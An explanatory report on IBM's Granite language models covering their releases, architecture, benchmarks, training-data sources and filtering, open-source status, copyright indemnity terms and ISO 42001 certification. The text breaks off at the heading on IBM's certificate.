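# IBM's Granite models: training-data disclosure, indemnity, certification and transparency scores

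## What Granite is and how its releases and licences changed from 2023 to 2026

Granite is a family of language models that IBM builds for businesses. IBM released the first models in September 2023 as a paid service on watsonx, its commercial AI platform, and since 2024 has published most of the family as free downloads. The models are small by current standards, and IBM promotes them more for the assurances it offers than for their ability. It describes their training data, promises to cover customers' costs if someone sues over intellectual property, and holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI work. It also scored 95 out of 100 in Stanford's 2025 index of AI developers' transparency.

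### Models, weights and training data

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a unit of text that is on average somewhat shorter than a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers. To train the model, the developer runs it over a vast quantity of text, called the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. An "8B" model has about eight billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

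A model's finished weights do not list the documents it was trained on. A bank that wants to summarise loan files with a model cannot search 16 gigabytes of weights for pirated books or strangers' medical records, so it has to rely on what the developer tells it. Companies have good reason to ask, because models sometimes repeat passages of their training text, and the owner of such a passage may sue. An insurer may also have to explain to a regulator how it chose the software that sorts its claims. A model that learned from abusive text can produce abuse under the name of the company using it.

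IBM made this its selling point from the start. "'Trust us' isn't an argument," it wrote in the launch announcement, *Building AI for business*. The announcement describes a governance, risk and compliance review for every dataset and a filter for hateful and profane sentences. IBM also said it wanted an auditable link from each finished model back to the exact version of the data used to train it, but did not claim to have achieved this.

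### From a watsonx service to free downloads

The launch models, Granite.13b.instruct and Granite.13b.chat, each had 13 billion parameters and fitted on a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. IBM trained them on one trillion tokens of web, academic, code, legal and financial text. They were proprietary, and customers used them through watsonx on IBM's terms.

IBM released its code models, which write and complete computer programs, under the Apache 2.0 licence in May 2024, and did the same with its general language models in October 2024 with Granite 3.0. Apache 2.0 is a permissive software licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the material, including commercially, but provides no warranty. A bank, for example, can run the model in its own data centre, so customer documents stay on site, and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Someone who only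 downloads the files has no contract with IBM.

Granite 3.0 was also trained on far more data, about 12 trillion tokens compared with one trillion the year before. The main models had 2 and 8 billion parameters, and IBM pitched them as "workhorses" for jobs such as classifying documents, summarising them and pulling out names, according to ITPro's *IBM just launched powerful new open source AI models*. ITPro also reported IBM's claim that the models matched or beat everything on the market, which is plausible only for models of about the same size. Even among those, Granite's lead was small on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. NVIDIA published scores of 52.27 for Granite 3.0 8B, 50.37 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 49.93 for Mistral 7B.

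Later Granite 3 releases could handle a wider range of tasks. In February 2025, IBM released Granite 3.2, which added step-by-step reasoning and the ability to read images. IBM also updated its separate forecasting models, which have fewer than 10 million parameters (IBM, 2025). It then released Granite 3.3 before changing the design.

### The hybrid design of Granite 4.0, and the return to a plain one

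Granite 4.0, released in October 2025, combined attention layers with Mamba layers to save memory. Most language models are transformers, built around attention layers, which use all the earlier tokens to predict the next one. To avoid repeating calculations, the software stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token in every attention layer, and this store grows with the text. In the published dimensions of Granite 4.2 8B, a later plain transformer, each of the 40 layers stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token at two bytes a number, which comes to about 164 kilobytes per token. A text of 131,072 tokens, the most that model accepts without a special extension, needs about 21 gigabytes, more than the model's weights, and a server working on ten such texts at once needs ten times that. A Mamba layer instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so its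 memory use does not grow with the text. The summary loses detail, so hybrid models keep some attention layers, which can still retrieve an exact name or figure from many pages back. Replacing nine in ten of the attention layers in this example with Mamba layers would shrink the store from 21 gigabytes to about 2, plus the fixed summaries.

IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* put the actual saving at over 70%. The largest of the new models, Granite-4.0-H-Small, had 32 billion parameters but used only 9 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. This reduces computation, though all 32 billion parameters still have to be held in memory. IBM meant the family to work alone or as cheap components in larger systems, alongside bigger reasoning models.

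IBM soon moved its main line away from the hybrid design. In late October 2025 it released very small "Nano" models, with 350 million and about 1.5 billion parameters, in both hybrid and ordinary transformer versions. The transformer versions were for settings where the hybrid might lack optimised software support (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Granite 4.1, released in April 2026, dropped Mamba altogether. Its three models, with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, are plain transformers that use all their parameters for every token. IBM trained them from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, moving in stages from general web text to more selective material. According to IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, the 8B model matches or beats the 32-billion-parameter hybrid on a range of tests, which IBM attributes to better data and more careful training after the initial phase. A buyer thus gets a smaller model of about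 the same ability but loses the hybrid's efficiency on long texts.

IBM released Granite 4.2 on 25 August 2026 in the same three sizes. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, unless the user switches that off. IBM developed this ability mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. IBM trained all three sizes on mathematics, science, coding and the use of software tools, then trained the two larger ones on longer tasks such as repairing code and searching for information. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, IBM reported a score of 66.41% for the 30B model, up from 45.76% for the 4.1 version.

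IBM gives two different accounts of where Granite 4.2 came from. The release post, IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, says it builds on the Granite 4.0 foundation models. The model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, names Granite-4.1-8B-Base as the parent of the 8B model. The card is almost certainly right, since the layer counts and sizes match those of 4.1 exactly and the main 4.0 models were hybrids. The discrepancy is small, but a customer tracing the model back to its data needs the correct parent.

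Not every Granite model comes under Apache 2.0, although according to the same card they all do. On the day of the 4.2 release, IBM also published two speech-recognition models and licensed one for non-commercial use only, because it had trained that model on restricted data. A company planning to use Granite commercially should therefore check each model's licence.

At the start of December 2026, Granite 4.2 was still the newest general language model in IBM's collections on the download site Hugging Face, as IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models* shows. IBM has so far used the number 5.0 only for specialised models. The latest is Granite Vision 5.0, a 4-billion-parameter model that extracts data from charts, tables and forms. Its language component is based on Granite 4.1 3B. IBM posted a compressed version of the model on 2 December under Apache 2.0, and Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル*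 (2026) estimates that this version can run in 4 gigabytes of memory.

### How capable the models are

Granite models are small, built for well-defined business tasks, and much weaker than the strongest systems. IBM's model card, *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), gives results for all three sizes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software, the 30B model resolved 57.00% of the problems and the 8B model 47.67%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete jobs by typing commands into a computer, the 30B model scored 29.24% and the 8B model 20.56%. Van Weelie (2026), in *IBM releases Granite 4.2*, notes that the SWE-bench figure comes from IBM's own testing.

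IBM's card compares the Granite sizes only with one another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists rivals' scores on the same test, Terminal-Bench 2.1: 88.3 for K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that Mozilla counts as open, and 88.8 for the closed model Sol. Developers report most such scores themselves and may have set up the test differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points between Granite and these models.

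Granite does better against models of its own size. In a chart of IFEval scores for the previous generation, IBM put Google's Gemma 4 31B first at 94.1, with Granite 4.1 30B at 89.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 89.1. For 4.2, IBM's product page, *Granite*, charts the 30B model against Gemma 4 31B and NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron 3 Super 120B. IBM claims there that its models compete with larger ones on business tasks at a fraction of the cost. Some numbers on that page differ from those on the card. On τ³-bench, a test of agents that hold conversations and use tools, the 3B model scores 66.34 on the product page and 45.78 on the card. The card's figure is an average, so the two may cover different parts of the test, but IBM does not explain the difference beside either number.

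Outside scores are available only second-hand. *Granite 4.2 30B*, a listing by Opper, which sells access to many firms' models, gives results that it describes as independent but does not name the tester. The model scored 64% on GPQA Diamond, close to IBM's own figure, which is some evidence that IBM did not inflate it. It scored 11% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line test. Its overall "Intelligence Index" is 5.5. For the older Granite 4.1 30B, Design for Online's *Granite 4.1 30B* reports an index of 14.7 from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The drop probably reflects a change in the index, since 4.2 did better than 4.1 on the science questions and the scientific programming test that both listings include.

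These points need not concern a company that wants to sort invoices. In its *Granite 4.2* documentation, IBM recommends the 3B model for devices with little computing power, the 8B for general business applications and the 30B for complex reasoning. Given the scores, the 30B recommendation is the hardest to defend.

IBM also uses and offers other developers' models. At the 2023 launch it was already adding Meta's Llama 2 and the code model StarCoder to watsonx, where customers can still choose other firms' models. On 13 August 2026, twelve days before Granite 4.2 came out, IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI that puts models such as GPT-5.6 into the platform IBM Consulting uses for client projects. A company that buys AI from IBM may therefore be getting another developer's model, which IBM's disclosures about Granite's training data do not cover.

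### Open weights and open source AI

Granite is a family of open-weights models, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. IBM calls Granite open source, which is a less exact term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, calls an AI system open source only if its developer releases the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

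Anyone with a program's source code can read how it works, change it and build it again. With only a model's weights, a user can run the model and train it further, but cannot see how the developer made it or repeat the work. Releasing the weights under Apache 2.0 gives users broad permissions but does not tell them how the model was made.

Granite meets the requirement for weights, but it is less certain that it meets the one for code. OSI's definition requires all the code used in training, including "the full specification of how the data was processed and filtered". A discussion on OSI's own forum, *IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*, mentions two tools that IBM has given to a Linux Foundation body: Docling, which converts documents into text a model can use, and Data Prep Kit, which cleans and filters data. The participant who opened the thread found this encouraging and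 thought the tools might show how IBM prepared Granite's data. But a general filtering tool does not show which settings IBM used or what data it removed. A later post notes that Granite 4.0 qualifies as a "Class III Open Model" under a separate grading scheme, and that the explanation of that grade does not mention OSI's definition. Nobody in the thread says whether Granite meets that definition.

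IBM publishes more about its training data than the licence requires, including the proportions of the Granite 4.1 training mix. The proportions alone are not enough to rebuild the mix. About 59% of the first phase came from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but anyone rebuilding it would also need to know which pages IBM kept. Unless IBM publishes the full selection and training procedure, "open weights" is the safer description of Granite.

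That would make Granite typical of open releases. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe OSI asks for. This finding is about the field, not a separate ruling on Granite. Mozilla also confuses the standard somewhat, because the ten points it prints as "the OSI definition" come from the older definition for software, which has no requirement about training data. Fuller openness is possible, though. In the survey's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

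## What IBM discloses about Granite's training data

IBM named most of the sources of Granite's training data up to version 4.0 and has described its filtering in detail. It says only an outside auditor and its subsidiary Red Hat have had direct access to the training data, and it has published only parts of the data. For the first Granite model, IBM released a description of the datasets, although Red Hat wrote that IBM had "released their specific training data."

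### The sources of Granite 13B

IBM Research's technical report *Granite Foundation Models* (2024) lists the 14 datasets on which IBM trained version 1 of its launch models. General web text came mainly from Common Crawl and Webhose, a supplier of web content. The other sources included 1.8 million scientific preprints, biomedical papers, US court opinions, patents, company filings going back to 1934, Stack Exchange posts, code from GitHub and old books from Project Gutenberg. The list does not show how much text each dataset contributed.

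IBM had collected 6.48 terabytes of data when training began, and 2.07 terabytes remained after filtering. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so 2.07 terabytes is about half a trillion tokens, but IBM trained version 1 on one trillion. IBM may have measured the size of compressed files, or trained on much of the text more than once.

For version 2, IBM continued training on another 1.5 trillion tokens, for a total of 2.5 trillion. It added newer Common Crawl snapshots, five finance datasets and one dataset of its own product documentation. The token counts imply 1 trillion for version 1, but elsewhere in the same report IBM gives 1.25 trillion, probably because it built the released models from a copy saved before that run ended.

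### How IBM clears and filters the data

Before IBM staff may use a dataset, they submit a request recording its owner, intended use, usage restrictions, any personal information in it and, "if available", its licence. A dataset can therefore enter the review without a recorded licence. If the dataset passes the technical, business and governance review, IBM adds it to a catalogue and downloads it.

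IBM described its filtering in its 2025 answers to a Stanford questionnaire, which appear in the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The filtering starts with a licence check that covers only code, with no equivalent check for each web page. For Granite 3.0, IBM looked up the licence of each file's repository on GitHub and kept only files under permissive licences, according to IBM's *Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024).

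IBM then removes all data collected from web addresses on a blocklist of sites known for pirated or harmful material. For Granite 13B, the list included sites from a 2022 review of notorious piracy markets. A blocklist covers only sites that someone has already reported, so it misses a novel that a reader copies onto an ordinary blog.

After extracting the text and identifying its language, IBM removes duplicates. For exact copies, the software computes a short fingerprint of each document, called a hash, and keeps one document per fingerprint. For near copies, it uses the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of text fragments they share divided by the number of distinct fragments in either:

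J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two versions of a press release that share 90 of their 100 distinct fragments have a Jaccard similarity of 0.9. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so IBM uses MinHash. The software turns each fragment into a number and keeps the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The software repeats this with different numberings to find groups of likely near copies, then fully compares documents only within those groups.

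The next filter removes hate, abuse and profanity. A model scores each sentence, and IBM drops documents that score too high. IBM also runs a virus scanner over the data, mainly to catch malicious code. The last main step is a quality check. For Granite 13B, IBM dropped documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, documents made up almost entirely of bullet points, and documents containing fewer than two of eight common English words such as "the" and "with". It also scored each document for its resemblance to Wikipedia. IBM gave numbers for these quality rules, but for the abuse filter in Granite 3.0 it said only that it removed documents above "a certain threshold".

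### What went into Granite 3

IBM's data collection had grown to 10 petabytes by 2025, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. Extracting the text reduced this to 700 terabytes, and IBM trained its models on a small part of the total.

IBM told Stanford that its five largest public sources were FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, its own web crawls, StarCoderData and GitHub Clean. FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline are filtered versions of Common Crawl, while StarCoderData and GitHub Clean are collections of code. IBM also licenses data from OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, the engineering society IEEE, and Scale, a data-labelling company. It pays OntoChem, IEEE and Scale a licence fee, and says its contract with Webhose forbids it to disclose the terms.

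About 80% of the documents other than code were in English. French was the next most common language at 2.3%, Korean and Arabic each made up about 0.2%, and IBM could not identify the language of 6.9%. By subject, finance and business made up 40% of documents, news and politics 10%, lifestyle 9%, and code 7%.

These are shares of the documents IBM acquired, before it sampled from them. The training mix can be quite different because documents vary widely in length and IBM draws more heavily on some sources than on others. For the main Granite 3.0 models, code made up 19% of the first 10 trillion training tokens and 10% of the final 2 trillion. That is 2.1 trillion of 12 trillion tokens, or 17.5%, two and a half times code's share by document.

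To set the proportions for the first stage, IBM trained thousands of tiny models, each with 10 million parameters, on random mixtures of data. For each subject area, it measured each tiny model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text. Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, so IBM subtracted the loss of a reference model trained only on that area. It chose the mixture with the lowest average difference. Other researchers could repeat this method, but the method does not show whose text IBM used.

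### The GneissWeb recipe

IBM has disclosed the most about GneissWeb, its filtered collection of English web text. Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) explain in *GneissWeb* how they reduced FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion.

IBM's researchers began by removing repeated passages. FineWeb's compilers had already removed near-identical documents, but the same legal notice could still appear at the foot of thousands of different pages. The researchers split the data into parts and, within each part, deleted any run of more than 50 tokens that had already appeared, so repeats in separate parts could survive. Removing repeats also reduces the risk that a model memorises a passage, which matters to a company worried about copyright claims.

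Two small classifiers then scored each page for quality. The researchers trained one of them on 200,000 good and 200,000 bad examples. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, wrote 190,000 of the good examples. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated highly for educational value.

Another filter used a readability score:

score = (words + words of three letters or fewer) / sentences

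A passage of 100 words, 40 of them short, in five sentences scores 28, and higher scores mean harder reading. Pages on science and health often score high for good reason, so the researchers adjusted the filter by subject. They also removed pages with an abnormal number of tokens for their length.

IBM tested GneissWeb by training otherwise similar models on it and on FineWeb. The GneissWeb models scored an average of 2.73 percentage points higher across 11 common benchmarks and 1.75 points higher across 20.

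IBM Research (2025) released GneissWeb's quality classifiers under Apache 2.0, and IBM has since given the recipe to the Linux Foundation. Common Crawl later published GneissWeb's annotations, so outsiders can largely work out which web pages IBM kept. These releases don't show how much of GneissWeb went into a particular Granite model.

### What IBM still disclosed for Granite 4

The Decoder reported that IBM trained all the Granite 4.0 models on the same 22 trillion tokens, from sources including Wikipedia, the web collections DCLM and GneissWeb, and parts of a third, TxT360. However, IBM told Stanford that two Granite 4 models were trained on 12 trillion tokens. It may have answered before it finished training them.

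With Granite 4.0, IBM also began publishing information about its models and datasets as JSON files, which software can read directly. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes this as a first step towards a full AI "bill of materials", a record of a model's datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. A bank could use such files to automatically reject any model with an unsuitable dataset licence, but it would depend on IBM to fill them in correctly.

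For Granite 4.1 and 4.2, which share the same initial training, IBM published detailed proportions but stopped naming most of the sources. Based on the shares IBM gives, about 6.7 trillion of the 14.5 trillion tokens in the first four phases, or 46%, came from Common Crawl. The rest appears under labels such as "Math", "Technical" and "Synthetic". To extend the 8B and 30B models to very long texts, IBM used a mixture of 80% books and 20% code, without naming the books. For Granite 13B, it had named Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly out of copyright in the United States, so a buyer worried about pirated books knows less about the newest models than about the first ones.

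IBM says in its model card that a full list of the Granite 4.2 training datasets is available on GitHub. When Kili Technology checked the documentation on 9 September 2026 for its *Data Story*, the folder for such disclosures contained only a notice that the files were "currently being prepared". Kili sells data-labelling services, so it has a commercial interest in training data, but anyone can check this finding. Kili also found no explanation of how IBM selected the "high-quality" part of Common Crawl, and no statement of IBM's rights to the Common Crawl text.

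IBM did publish one large dataset from this generation, CodeAlchemy, which contains about 977 billion tokens of synthetic code that IBM generated with OpenAI's open-weights GPT-OSS models. The Granite 4.1 proportions do not show which categories include this code. The "Synthetic" category contains only about 350 billion tokens, so most of the generated code must be under other labels, probably "Code".

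### Permissive datasets and unlicensed pages

IBM describes the Granite 3.0 data as "license-permissible". For web text, this can refer to the licence that compilers put on the dataset. Compilers cannot grant rights that belong to the people who wrote the pages.

A company can comply with a dataset's licence while training on an essay whose author never agreed to that use. FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb, is an example. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on another language model, FineWeb-2's licence allows commercial use subject to Common Crawl's own terms. The text may contain names and phone numbers, and people can use a form to ask the compilers to remove them.

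IBM's descriptions of its training data are unclear about copyright. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026), a paper by IBM's researchers, describes GneissWeb as "composed exclusively of open, commercial-friendly sources", although it derives from a general crawl of the web. IBM Research also says that its researchers "avoided copyrighted content". This cannot be literally true, because in most countries a text is under copyright as soon as someone writes it, and the IEEE papers IBM licenses are copyrighted too. IBM may mean that it avoided sources known to be pirated, a narrower claim that the blocklist supports. The law on whether a developer needs each author's permission varies by country.

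### Text from other models

IBM told Stanford that it had generated synthetic data for Granite with two Mixtral models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and two of its own Granite code models. It used the data to teach Granite to reason, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use software tools. IBM says it used only open models with non-restrictive licences for instruction data.

Such a licence lets IBM use the output, but does not reveal the other model's training data. Gohari and colleagues, who work at IBM, wrote that the training data of Mixtral and Meta's Llama 3 "remain inaccessible to the public". In its answers, IBM does not trace Phi's training data either. If Mixtral had memorised a paragraph from a novel and repeated it in a training example, the paragraph would enter Granite's data as synthetic text. IBM's record of its own documents would identify Mixtral as the source, but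 not the novel.

Mistral's models also influenced which answers IBM rewarded. For Granite 3.0, IBM trained a reward model, which scores answers during later training, on pairs of better and worse answers. If two answers have scores a and b, the model's predicted probability that the first is better is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

and training adjusts the scores to match the recorded preferences. For about 866,000 of these pairs, IBM simply treated an answer from a Mixtral model as better than one from the smaller Mistral 7B. IBM therefore had Granite learn partly from the preferred style of a model whose training data it could not inspect.

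### The people who wrote new data

IBM told Stanford that it "did not acquire net new human-generated data", but it licenses data from Scale, whose business relies on people who write and label examples. Both statements can be true if IBM licensed a dataset that already existed, because Stanford counts human data as new only if the developer acquired it specifically to build the model.

IBM's other documents are harder to reconcile with the answer. In the Granite 3.0 report, IBM says that people at its offices around the world contributed example prompts for safety training. IBM Research also says that a company called DataForce collected more safety data, and that people at another company, Defined.ai, supplied varied examples for IBM's synthetic-data tools. IBM used some of the Defined.ai data for small add-ons to Granite, which may be why it left that work out of the answer. For Granite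 4.2, IBM lists "human-authored data" as a source.

Because IBM reported no new human data, it also answered "not applicable" when Stanford asked about the workers' instructions, pay, location and protections. A buyer cannot learn from these answers how Scale's workers were treated.

IBM says that the datasets marked as its own in the Granite 3.0 report, without a link, are not public. They include a million examples of tool use and a synthetic set called Product Feedback, which IBM made to address "real user concerns" from watsonx. IBM says it does not train Granite on customers' watsonx prompts. Both statements can be true if staff summarised complaints and a model wrote the examples, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the data.

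### Whether a writer can find their own page

IBM could probably tell a writer whether it had trained on a particular page. Petros Zerfos, who leads IBM's data engineering team for generative AI, told IBM Research, "We track the full lineage and provenance of the exact documents used for training." IBM also keeps a record of most of the data it discards.

Without IBM's help, a writer can only partly check whether Granite was trained on their work. FineWeb is public and includes the address of each page, so the writer can search it for a page and then use the GneissWeb annotations to see whether that page passed IBM's filters. If it did, IBM probably used it for Granite 4.0, but this is not certain, because a developer may train on only a sample of a dataset. To check for IBM's own crawls, a website owner can search the server logs for visits from IBMCrawlerBot. However, IBM says only that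 it "often" uses that name, and a visit does not show that the page was used to train a model.

Site owners can also exclude IBM's crawler, IBMCrawlerBot, using robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. IBM says its crawler checks this file for every address. Blocking the crawler does not affect copies that Common Crawl has already collected.

For Granite 4.1 and 4.2, the writer does not know which datasets to search. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the top 10% of the domain names they crawled. Kili Technology found no such summary for the Granite 4 family in September 2026. A summary might list a large news site but probably not a small blog.

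## What the indemnity and the ISO 42001 certificate cover

Companies that cannot inspect Granite's training data have two formal assurances. IBM promises to defend some customers against copyright and patent claims over the model, but this does not cover people who download Granite for free. An outside auditor has also certified IBM's procedures for managing Granite's development, though not the models themselves.

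### The lawsuits an indemnity is for

A copyright owner can sue over a model's training data or its outputs. In a suit over training data, the owner alleges that the developer copied books, articles or code without permission to build the model, so the developer is the natural target. In a suit over outputs, the owner alleges that the model reproduced protected text in an answer. A company that publishes an infringing answer has made its own copy, so the owner can sue that company directly.

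Copyright settlements can be very large. In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued the developer of the Claude models for downloading books from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the most common award in copyright cases. The legal maximum is $150,000 per work. Several appeals followed, mostly over lawyers' fees, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

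Anthropic was the only defendant, so an indemnity for Claude's business customers would not have applied. The settlement left authors free to sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

### The terms of IBM's promise

IBM (2023) announced on 28 September 2023 that its standard intellectual property protection, similar to that for its hardware and software, would apply to the models it develops for watsonx. On its current Granite page, IBM says that it does not cap its liability under this indemnity and that, unlike some other providers, it does not require customers to indemnify it in return for using its models.

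The detailed terms are in IBM's general contracts, such as the *Client Relationship Agreement for G-Cloud 15* (2025), the version for public bodies in the United Kingdom. If a third party claims that a product bought from IBM under this contract infringes a patent or copyright, IBM will defend the customer and pay any amount that a court finally awards or that is agreed in a settlement IBM approves. The customer must notify IBM promptly and let it control the defence.

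For most other claims, the agreement caps IBM's liability at 125% of what the customer paid for the product, counting at most 12 months of recurring charges. This cap could be very low because Granite is so cheap. IBM's *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai* lists Granite-4.0-H-Small at about 6.4 cents per million input tokens and 26.5 cents per million output tokens. A firm that uses a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a year pays about $90, which would make the cap about $113. Payments to third parties over infringement are exempt from the cap, and without that exemption the indemnity would be almost worthless to such a firm.

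The exemption does not cover the customer's own losses. If a firm had to withdraw a product because of a copyright claim, it could not recover lost profits under the agreement. The indemnity also excludes claims over trademarks, privacy or defamation.

The agreement excludes claims based on non-IBM products, items that IBM did not provide, and violations caused by the customer's own content or materials. "Content" includes everything users enter into the service. If an employee pastes in a newspaper article and publishes Granite's light rewrite of it, IBM probably won't cover the newspaper's claim against the employer. IBM also excludes claims over an outdated version if the customer could have avoided the claim by using the current one, which matters to a bank that wants to keep the same model for years.

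This clause does not require the customer to indemnify IBM, which fits IBM's public statement. But IBM's US cloud contract does require customers to indemnify IBM for claims over their own content and for violations of law, according to *IBM Cloud Services Agreement Review & Rating*, an analysis by the contract-rating company TermScout.

### Whether the promise extends to outputs

The UK clause applies to IBM products and does not mention outputs, so IBM could argue that a paragraph written by Granite is not an IBM product. IBM contradicts that reading most clearly in *Models*, a page for the document-conversion service Docling for IBM watsonx, where it extends the indemnity to "the output that is generated by covered models". Covered models include IBM's own and some third-party models on watsonx.ai. IBM caps its liability for the third-party models but not for its own.

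This is good evidence that IBM means to cover Granite's outputs, but it is not conclusive, because the page is for a different product, sits on a test server and refers readers to a service description for the terms. Product-specific documents override IBM's general agreement, so a buyer should ask for the watsonx.ai service description and check that the indemnity covers outputs.

IBM also forbids Granite users to generate output that infringes copyright. The ban makes sense for deliberate copying, but a model can repeat a paragraph from a novel in response to an innocent question. IBM does not explain on its Granite page whether that would break the rule, or whether a customer who broke the rule would lose the indemnity. If customers did lose it, the ban would remove most of the protection for outputs.

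IBM's rivals offer similar indemnities. Microsoft defends customers and pays judgments over AI-generated output from products such as Copilot and the Azure OpenAI Service, according to *The IP Risk That Enterprise Buyers Are Not Accounting For*, by the consultancy Redress Compliance. Redress also warns that customers who fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own data may lose OpenAI's protection. Anthropic's indemnity covers outputs and the data Anthropic used for training, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

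### On watsonx, downloaded or fine-tuned

A firm that uses Granite on watsonx.ai has the indemnity, subject to the doubt about outputs. The platform also offers models from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and IBM's *Foundation model terms of use in watsonx.ai* warns that some models there are non-IBM products, which the standard clause excludes. A developer who replaces Granite with Llama could therefore remove the firm's protection without noticing. IBM's undated list of supported models includes Granite 4.0 but not 4.1 or 4.2, so a firm that wants a newer model would first need to confirm that watsonx.ai offers it.

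Anyone who downloads the same weights from Hugging Face has no indemnity. IBM says it indemnifies only those of its models that customers access from watsonx.ai, and the Apache 2.0 licence doesn't include an indemnity. Users of IBM's free Granite demo aren't covered either, since IBM's *Terms of use* make them "solely responsible for outputs".

Running the model on one's own machines does not remove the indemnity. IBM's *International Passport Advantage Agreement* (2024), which covers installed software as well as cloud services, has the same infringement clause. A bank that must keep its documents on site could ask to get Granite as part of a paid IBM product, with written confirmation that the indemnity applies. If it also uses a free download for some jobs, it should keep records of which copy produced each output.

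Coverage is least clear for fine-tuned models, which a firm has trained further on its own examples, changing the weights. In 2023, IBM told businesses they could combine their own data with its models and still have its "client protections". Free downloads have no such protection, whether or not a firm fine-tunes them. The UK clause does not settle whether a model fine-tuned on watsonx is covered.

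Suppose an insurer fine-tunes Granite on a textbook it had no right to copy. If the model then repeats the textbook, the exclusion for customer materials applies. If it repeats a novel that was in IBM's training data, the insurer can reasonably argue that the fault lies in IBM's product. IBM could reply that the altered weights are an item it did not provide. That reply would be stronger under the US cloud contract, which TermScout reads as excluding claims that result from modifications. The two sides might also disagree about where the passage came from, especially if IBM has not published the list of training sources.

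A contract can deal with this in advance. Terms.Law, a lawyer's website, offers a sample clause under which the vendor does not have to cover claims over the customer's fine-tuning material but stays responsible for the base model. A firm that plans to fine-tune Granite could ask IBM for similar wording.

### Is the indemnity evidence of clean data?

IBM calls the indemnity "a testament to the rigor" of its development and testing. It is some evidence of that, because an uncapped promise is riskier for a developer that suspects its data will lead to lawsuits. But a developer can offer an indemnity without having clean data, since Anthropic also indemnifies its customers and ended up paying $1.5 billion over pirated books it had downloaded.

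The promise is also less costly to IBM than "uncapped" suggests. IBM pays only if someone makes a claim against a paying customer, and authors with a complaint about training data have more reason to sue IBM itself. IBM would bear the cost of that suit with or without an indemnity. IBM also does not promise that Granite infringes nobody's rights, and the UK agreement excludes any implied warranty of non-infringement.

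The indemnity therefore mainly transfers risk, and is only weak evidence of how large that risk is. IBM's lists of sources and its account of its filters are better evidence. A record of claims would also help, but IBM's public descriptions of the indemnity do not mention any. Even a successful claim might leave little public record if IBM settled it privately.

### What an ISO 42001 audit checks

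The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* describes ISO 42001, published in December 2023, as the AI counterpart of ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 27001 for information security. To be certified, an organisation must decide who is responsible for its AI systems, assess their risks and their effects on people, set rules for data and testing, and keep records. It must also check whether people follow the rules and correct what goes wrong. In a "statement of applicability", it records which of the standard's listed controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a model and no limit on how much copyrighted text its training data may contain.

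Audits normally have two stages. Auditors first read the organisation's documents to see whether the management system is complete on paper. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether it works in practice. For example, if a developer's rules require legal clearance for every dataset, an auditor might pick 20 datasets and ask for the clearance records. If all 20 records are in order, the developer passes on that point, even if one dataset contains a pirated novel that the legal review missed.

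Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a non-conformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, and the organisation must correct it before it can get a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is usually enough. Certificates typically last three years, with regular checks during that time. The certificate that CIS (2026), an Austrian certification body, issued to the Semantic Web Company runs from April 2026 to April 2029. It covers the company's "artificial intelligence management system" and cites a dated version of the statement of applicability.

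### IBM's certificate

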